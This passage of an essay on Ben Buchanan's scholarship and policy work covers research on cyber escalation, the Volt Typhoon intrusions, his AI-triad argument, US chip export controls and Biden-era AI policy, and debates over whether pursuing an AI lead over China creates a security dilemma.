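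Some scholars have gone further and claimed that cyber options help to calm a crisis. This is harder to show than that hacking seldom makes a crisis worse, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, objected that the studies behind the scholars' claim were not designed to test it.

Records of real operations avoid the artificiality of games. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness built datasets of cyber incidents between rival states. Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen analyzed data from 2000 to 2016 for the Cato Institute and found few attacks that aimed at a dramatic, decisive effect. "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them," they wrote. They also warned that the Trump administration's more offensive policy made escalation more likely. Like the company reports Buchanan used, these records omit operations that nobody exposed, including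 covert retaliation. They also contain no military crisis between the United States and either China or Russia.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case, because a mistake could be catastrophic. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) argued that a state could mistake spying on its nuclear systems for an attack on them, and feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a wargame with 580 players to test a related fear in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Worry about cyber vulnerabilities gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The researchers saw a greater danger in states that were too confident in their ability to hack the other side's nuclear forces.

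In a newer game, Tantalus, players choose an action, receive any threats from their opponents and then decide whether to change course, so the game records what they would have done if nobody had threatened them. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) analysed 394 games with 1,090 players. Threats were about as effective against planned cyber operations as against physical attacks, but players made them far less often when they expected a cyber operation. They seemed to accept hacking as inevitable. Buchanan expects alarm instead, although his theory concerns the most important networks at the most tense moments.

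Robert Jervis, whose work Buchanan had applied, took a position between the two camps. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), he and Jason Healey argued that the effect of hacking depends on the political situation. It can ease tensions in calmer times, but in an acute crisis it can push rivals towards war. Lindsay's examples come mostly from calmer times, while Buchanan's fears concern acute crises.

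### Buchanan and Cunningham on a crisis between the United States and China

Buchanan responded to the evidence most thoroughly in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*. He and Cunningham chose a crisis between the United States and China as the case most likely to confirm his fears. They described four ways leaders might react if they found an intruder.

| Pathway | How leaders see the intrusion | Other pressures on them | Do they use force? |
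|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent escalation | A serious threat | None needed | Yes |
| Deliberate escalation | Serious but tolerable | Political or military reasons to escalate | Yes |
| Bluster | Not a serious threat | None needed | No |
| Countervailing pressures | A serious threat | Political or military reasons for restraint | No |

Inadvertent escalation is the pathway closest to the cybersecurity dilemma. Buchanan and Cunningham identified three things, besides the fear of losing important forces, that could lead a government to escalate this way. A crisis makes leaders more likely to assume hostile intent. Surprise can turn into anger, which makes people more willing to take risks. And the specialists who would recognise an intrusion as routine may not be present when senior officials discuss it.

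No such crisis had occurred since both countries developed these capabilities, so they studied official documents, military writings and procedures. They found that American officials understood the danger but had become more confident about managing it. Obama's directive had put risky operations through a slow process in which many agencies could object. In 2018 Trump signed a secret memorandum that gave commanders more freedom. Michael Sulmeyer, Buchanan's co-author and former director at Harvard, defended the new approach. He had become an adviser to the head of US Cyber Command, and he and the head wrote that the command could "impose costs while responsibly managing escalation".

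The Chinese sources were older and scarcer. The 2013 textbook described how easily spying can turn into attack, but it rated the chance of reconnaissance causing a crisis or war as "not high". Buchanan and Cunningham found no evidence that the Chinese military had procedures for this danger. Washington and Beijing also had no hotline for military cyber incidents, though Washington had one with Moscow.

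They concluded that the evidence did not clearly support the fear of inadvertent escalation, but did not show it to be a myth either. They also cautioned that China may have held back because its conventional forces were much weaker than America's, a gap that was narrowing. If so, past restraint owed less to the nature of hacking than the incident data suggest, and it may not last.

### Volt Typhoon

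The United States has since discovered foreign intruders in its infrastructure on a large scale. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that from mid-2021 Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, broke into communications, transport, utility and other organisations on the US mainland and on Guam, a US island in the Pacific. In May 2023 Microsoft judged with "medium confidence" that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

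Later American assessments of China's intent were firmer. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, stated that China was keeping hidden access to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a war. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* distinguished Volt Typhoon, which showed an ability to sabotage military facilities, from Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group that spied on telephone networks. These assessments draw partly on the kind of network entered, which Buchanan had recognised as a clue to intent.

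China usually fiercely denies such accusations, as CPO Magazine's *WSJ: China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyber Attacks in Secret Meeting* noted. But according to a Wall Street Journal report that Schneier quoted in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024 linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. Though their remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. The account comes from unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper.

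If the account of Volt Typhoon is accurate, the campaign confirms the first pillar of Buchanan's theory but fits the rest less well. China broke into American networks early to prepare for a possible conflict, and the United States appears to have understood this roughly correctly. The danger then comes more from a real dispute over Taiwan than from a misunderstood defensive intrusion. Fear may still play a part in that dispute, since Beijing can see American support for Taiwan as a threat while Washington sees it as protection.

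The American response has stayed well short of force. In August 2026 federal authorities disrupted a China-backed operation that had used hijacked internet-connected devices against important industries and federal agencies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). Two months later, *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described new research on a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. This restraint supports Lindsay, although the discoveries did not come during a military crisis.

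But the intrusions have strengthened the case for more American hacking. Ferren and colleagues want the government to prioritise offensive operations against Chinese hacking campaigns, alongside better defences, even though they found that earlier operations had not seriously weakened China's capacity. In a separate article, *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, Ferren called an "offense-first strategy" a dangerous miscalculation at a time when American defences were deteriorating. Rivals can therefore keep responding to intrusions with more intrusions for years without armed conflict.

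### Hacking as routine competition

Buchanan's second book, *The Hacker and the State* (2020), is about this kind of continuing contest. In the subtitle, Buchanan calls cyber attacks "the new normal of geopolitics", and the book's three parts cover espionage, attack and destabilisation, according to Samuel (2022), whose *Review of John Arquilla, Bitskrieg* also covers Buchanan's book. States use hacking to steal secrets, sabotage opponents and interfere in elections. Samuel notes that Buchanan found few states have managed to deter anyone with it, because a hacking operation is a poor way to send a clear message. The ambiguous conversation in Geneva suggests that even diplomats find it hard to explain such an operation.

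In a 2020 interview with GJIA, *Dr. Ben Buchanan on Cybersecurity Challenges in Democracy and Statecraft*, Buchanan compared hacking to covert operations and said cyber attacks had killed far fewer people than experts once feared. He also discussed why the Obama administration had not pushed back harder against Russian interference in 2016. According to Michael Daniel, officials had worried about what Russia might do next, and Buchanan thought Russia might have deterred them. The officials' fear led to caution rather than escalation, as Lindsay had said it could.

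This brought Buchanan closer to his critics about everyday hacking, but he was still concerned about crises, as *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* showed later the same year. His view of the remedies changed more clearly. The first book had recommended that the most capable states build trust with each other. In the interview he was "pretty skeptical" of meaningful cooperation between adversaries, because states seemed content to compete and any agreement would be hard to verify and enforce. He and Cunningham still suggested modest steps towards a military dialogue, such as asking Cyber Command to explain how it manages the risk of escalation. But if rivals will not cooperate, a state must rely mainly on measures it can take alone, above all better defence of its own networks.

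## From hacking to AI: the later writing and the White House

Buchanan became interested in AI while working on his first book. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he dated the interest to 2014 or 2015. He said he had come to see hacking as a game of "cops and robbers on the internet", whereas AI raised questions about intelligence itself and would affect far more of life. He was recalling this ten years later, but his publications support his account.

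### Machine learning at Harvard

Four months after *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* came out, Buchanan and Taylor Miller published *Machine Learning for Policymakers* (2017), an explanation of the technology for officials without technical training. Miller was a medical student who used machine learning to predict patients' outcomes. Their paper began the AI work of Buchanan's research group at Harvard, according to *Cyber Security Project Launches Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Dugas, 2018).

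The paper uses spam filters to show what was new about machine learning. An older filter follows a fixed rule, such as blocking any email with "cheap imported drugs" in the subject line, and a spammer can evade it by replacing "cheap" with "discounted". A machine learning program starts with emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam. It predicts the label of each one, measures its error with a "cost function", and adjusts its settings until the error is as small as possible. It can then classify emails it has not seen.

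Buchanan and Miller attributed machine learning's successes to "innovative algorithms, powerful computers, and rich data". These three make up Buchanan's later AI triad, but in 2017 he did not single out computing power. The paper has a section on the importance of data. Its summary recommends that governments encourage the sharing of useful data, study bias in existing systems and fund research on privacy, security and explainability. None of these recommendations concerns chips or keeping the technology from a rival.

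### The AI triad and the case for controlling chips

At Georgetown, Buchanan worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre founded in 2019 to advise governments on new technology. His CSET paper "The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy" (2020) describes modern AI as computing power running algorithms that learn from data. This division helps policymakers because governments influence each part differently. Better algorithms come from skilled researchers, so they depend on education and immigration. Data raises questions of access, privacy and bias. Computing power depends on chips, which a government can subsidise at home and stop companies from selling abroad.

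The same summer, in a Foreign Affairs article called "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong", he argued that Washington worried too much about data and too little about computing power. He told ChinaTalk that the "scaling laws" had convinced him. Early in 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a language model's error in predicting text falls steadily as its developers use more computing power. The error is proportional to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is the amount of computing, so ten times the computing reduces the error by about 11 per cent. This pattern held over a very wide range of computing power, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released that May, showed that a much larger model could do many new things.

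If performance depends on computing power, a country that cannot get enough advanced chips will struggle to keep up. Chips are also easier to control than the other two parts of the triad. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or data, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they rely on equipment from a handful of countries. Unlike hacking tools, chips are physical goods that officials can count, although smugglers can still move them.

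The scaling laws do not show how much military advantage a better model brings, and a country with fewer chips can make up part of the gap with more efficient algorithms. In *The New Fire* (2022), Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie used the triad to explain AI to general readers and argued that democracies could shape the technology to their own advantage.

### AI-assisted hacking, in 2020 and since

Buchanan also kept writing about hacking. In "Automating Cyber Attacks", a November 2020 CSET paper, he and four colleagues examined which stages of an attack machine learning would help with. They found that most attackers had little need for it because simple methods and ordinary automation already worked well. This agreed with his earlier finding that victims often mistake crude hacking for sophisticated hacking.

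In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in which programs tried to find and exploit flaws in one another's software. The programs were much worse at this than the best human hackers. Buchanan pushed for a new contest in 2023, and DARPA ran it over the next two years. By the time of the ChinaTalk interview, Google's Big Sleep system had discovered significant zero-days, and the AI company Anthropic had reported on a hacking campaign, which it attributed to China, in which AI carried out key parts by itself. Buchanan disclosed that he advises Anthropic but said he had no part in its report. Attackers have used AI agents far more since then.

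This doesn't make the 2020 finding wrong for its time, and simple attacks still work. But AI can now do work that used to require scarce experts, so an attacker who doesn't need AI may still use it to save time and money.

Faster hacking could affect the cybersecurity dilemma in two ways. If AI shortens the preparation for an attack, states will have less reason to hide in a rival's network for years beforehand. If AI also reduces the resources needed for intrusions, states could attempt many more, and their rivals could then discover more intruders.

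Buchanan is cautiously optimistic about the long run. He told ChinaTalk that a program able to find every flaw would let companies fix their code before releasing it, which could eventually give defenders the advantage. Such a program would achieve much of what he wanted from baseline defences, without depending on people to follow advice they often ignore. But he first expects a "substantial transition period" in which intelligence agencies will want to use the same program to find flaws in their rivals' networks. A foreign government could not tell from the program alone which use its owner intended.

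### How he came to the White House

Buchanan joined the White House in 2021 and became director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. From June 2023 to January 2025 he was Special Advisor for AI, working from the office of the chief of staff.

The record suggests that Buchanan's writing on AI led to these posts more than his first book did. In *U.S. Priorities for Domestic and International AI Governance* (2024), a CSIS interview with the think tank's Gregory Allen, Buchanan connected his part in the chip controls to his 2020 article on computing power. Allen praised the 2017 machine learning paper when introducing him. The book probably mattered too, because it had helped to establish him as a scholar, but neither man mentioned it.

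He also already knew some of his future colleagues. The 2017 paper thanks Tarun Chhabra and "Teddy Collins" for comments on a draft, and Buchanan gave both names to ChinaTalk when listing the small group that pushed for chip controls inside the White House. "Teddy" is almost certainly Tantum Collins, his later co-author. Collins's career fits, since he spent five years at Google DeepMind and then worked at the White House science office and the National Security Council, according to Penguin Random House's *Tantum Collins*. CSET's *Tantum Collins* also lists a research fellowship at Buchanan's own centre. These connections show that several members of the group had been discussing AI together for years, but they don't show who recruited whom.

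### The chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Buchanan told CSIS that he, Chhabra, Chris McGuire and others had seen that the United States and its partners controlled the supply of something AI depended on. They made the case to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. In a speech that September, Sullivan had said the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

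The government justified the rules by pointing to Chinese military uses of the chips, including work on nuclear weapons. Buchanan maintained that these uses were reason enough, whatever one expected from future AI. But he had also believed, since before he joined the government, that the most advanced AI would matter for national security. Allen thought allies would have accepted the policy more easily if the government had explained that view in 2022. Buchanan doubted it and noted that Japan and the Netherlands later joined the restrictions on equipment.

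He was one of the group's hardliners and told ChinaTalk that his position was "maximalist". With hindsight, he would have restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, much earlier and used a different test for which chips to ban. The 2022 rules applied to chips that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. In 2023 the government closed that gap, partly by looking at how much computing a chip does for its size.

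Buchanan did not claim credit for the equipment rules, which he left to other experts, or for the memory restrictions of December 2024, in which he had no part. He also thought the controls needed enforcement to work. He quoted a saying of his Commerce Department colleagues, "you don't dam half a river", when Allen raised reports of large-scale smuggling.

### Company commitments, the executive order and the memorandum

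His later post also covered domestic policy. In July 2023, a month after he took it, seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their systems for dangers before release. He told CSIS that these promises became the basis of a code of conduct that the G7 adopted that October. His part in negotiating the promises is less clear than his part in the chip controls.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered the use of AI in fields such as healthcare, hiring and housing, and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. At first the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. This definition relies on computing power, much as Buchanan's triad would suggest. But many officials worked on the order, and that choice cannot be traced to him.

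The order also called for the national security memorandum on AI, which Biden signed in October 2024. Buchanan told CSIS that AI was the first revolutionary technology the Defense Department had not funded, so the government understood it less well than it had understood nuclear weapons or radar. The memorandum directed agencies to use advanced AI more while following rules against abuses. It also assigned Buchanan's office to work out how to supply enough electricity for data centres. In its last days the administration issued an order to speed up data centre construction.

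President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office but kept more of the rest. In their Foreign Affairs essay *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) reviewed what had survived by late 2025.

| Policy | Buchanan's part | Position by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | One of the small group that proposed them | Partly kept; in July 2025 Trump reversed an April decision to cut China off from newer chips |
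| Company commitments | Used them in American diplomacy; his part in the talks is unclear | Voluntary, so there was no rule to revoke |
| Executive Order 14110 | Helped to prepare it and carry it out | Revoked in January 2025 |
| National security memorandum | Helped to prepare it and led the work on energy | Still in force, but with little progress on many of its provisions |

The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up to test new models with companies' consent, also survived under a new name. Buchanan and Collins welcomed the role that Trump's AI plan gave it. Both had worked on the policies themselves, so they were not neutral judges. They were more critical of Trump's cuts to clean energy and his restrictions on foreign students and workers.

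### The case for a lead

In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming* (2025), an interview by Ezra Klein of the New York Times quoted in a forum post of the same name, Buchanan described the Biden administration's work as a foundation for something that would arrive only after Biden left office. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

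*The AI Grand Bargain* is his fullest recent statement of what should come next. American companies had built the best AI with little government help, but Buchanan and Collins thought this approach was reaching its limits. They cited an Anthropic estimate that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. China already produced more than twice as much electricity as the United States. They argued that the government should help companies obtain power, attract foreign scientists and protect their models from spies. In return, companies should help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. The essay discloses that Buchanan advises Anthropic, which would benefit from some of these measures, but he had been making the argument about computing power since 2020.

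Buchanan thinks a lead is not enough. He told ChinaTalk that the chip controls only buy time, and that if the country wastes it, "we get zero points". His example is the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany used to greater effect in 1940. He added that he would never advise a country to stake its whole future on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but he would not advise it to give up first place in AI either.

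Buchanan and Collins developed the argument in *The Bitter Struggle*, a book that Penguin Random House scheduled for 10 November 2026. The bookseller Schweitzer lists its subtitle as "Superintelligence, Superpowers, and the Fate of the World". According to the publisher's summary, they argue that democracies must win the contest with autocracies, and that the deepest conflict will be within democracies, over choices such as security versus liberty. The publisher also claims that whoever controls the most advanced AI will have "a power unlike any in history". This is advertising, but it shows how high Buchanan, Collins and their publisher think the stakes are.

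### Does seeking a lead create a security dilemma?

Buchanan and Collins never mention the security dilemma in their essay, though competition over AI seems a natural subject for the ideas in Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. They discuss at length what China might do with AI but say very little about how China might interpret what the United States does with it.

His present position is still consistent with the book. If Beijing means to use AI to dominate others, this is not a security dilemma in the strict sense, and reassurance will not help. Export controls are also less ambiguous than the defensive intrusions that the book found so alarming, because China can read the rules and does not have to guess why a hidden intruder is in its networks. The book recommended steps that a state can take alone, and by 2020 Buchanan doubted that adversaries would cooperate. The essay's proposals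 for protecting American laboratories from spies are close to the baseline defences he had always favoured. A lead might even make caution easier, because a country that is well ahead has more time to work on safety.

The evidence about China's aims is the weak point. Buchanan and Collins cite Chinese theft of technology and close ties between Chinese AI companies and the armed forces. A state that wanted to dominate others would do these things, but so would one afraid of falling behind.

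The case that he has departed from the book is stronger. The book's central lesson was that a government should consider how its protective measures look to a rival. In the essay, the authors describe China's military use of commercial AI as a reason for concern, then a few pages later recommend that the United States do the same. They write that the country that is faster to adopt AI in hacking will be better able to protect its own networks and "penetrate others'". They count this simply as an advantage, whereas in 2017 Buchanan would have asked how the other countries would react when they found out.

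They also assume that the world benefits from American leadership in setting technical standards. That may be true, but the book had warned that a government confident in its own political system can overlook the fear it causes. Trying to keep as large a lead as possible makes this worse, because Beijing cannot tell how large a lead would satisfy Washington. Sullivan himself has since written in Foreign Affairs that the United States needs "a clear definition of success" in its rivalry with China.

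How dangerous this is depends partly on what the winner would gain. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* presents superintelligence as a decisive military advantage and the survival of the free world as the stake. If Chinese leaders believe that too, the argument for winning the race also gives them a reason to do something desperate before the United States builds it, much as Germany's generals felt they could not wait in 1914. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues instead that neither country can achieve real dominance. That would make a desperate act less likely, but it would also weaken the case for seeking the largest possible lead.

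Other writers object to the race itself. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, the journalist Robert Wright and his host looked for an alternative to declaring an arms race with China but admitted they had no great answers. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the race is more dangerous than the uncertain period before AGI arrives, or less. The possibility that the uncertain period is more dangerous resembles Buchanan's point about the danger of partial knowledge.

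The government he served did try some reassurance. Buchanan told CSIS that China had co-sponsored an American-led United Nations resolution on AI, and that 56 countries had signed a declaration on the military use of AI. China did not sign the declaration. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These were modest steps of the kind Buchanan had recommended between powerful rivals in his 2017 book. *The AI Grand Bargain* proposes cooperation on standards with other democracies, but no talks with Beijing.
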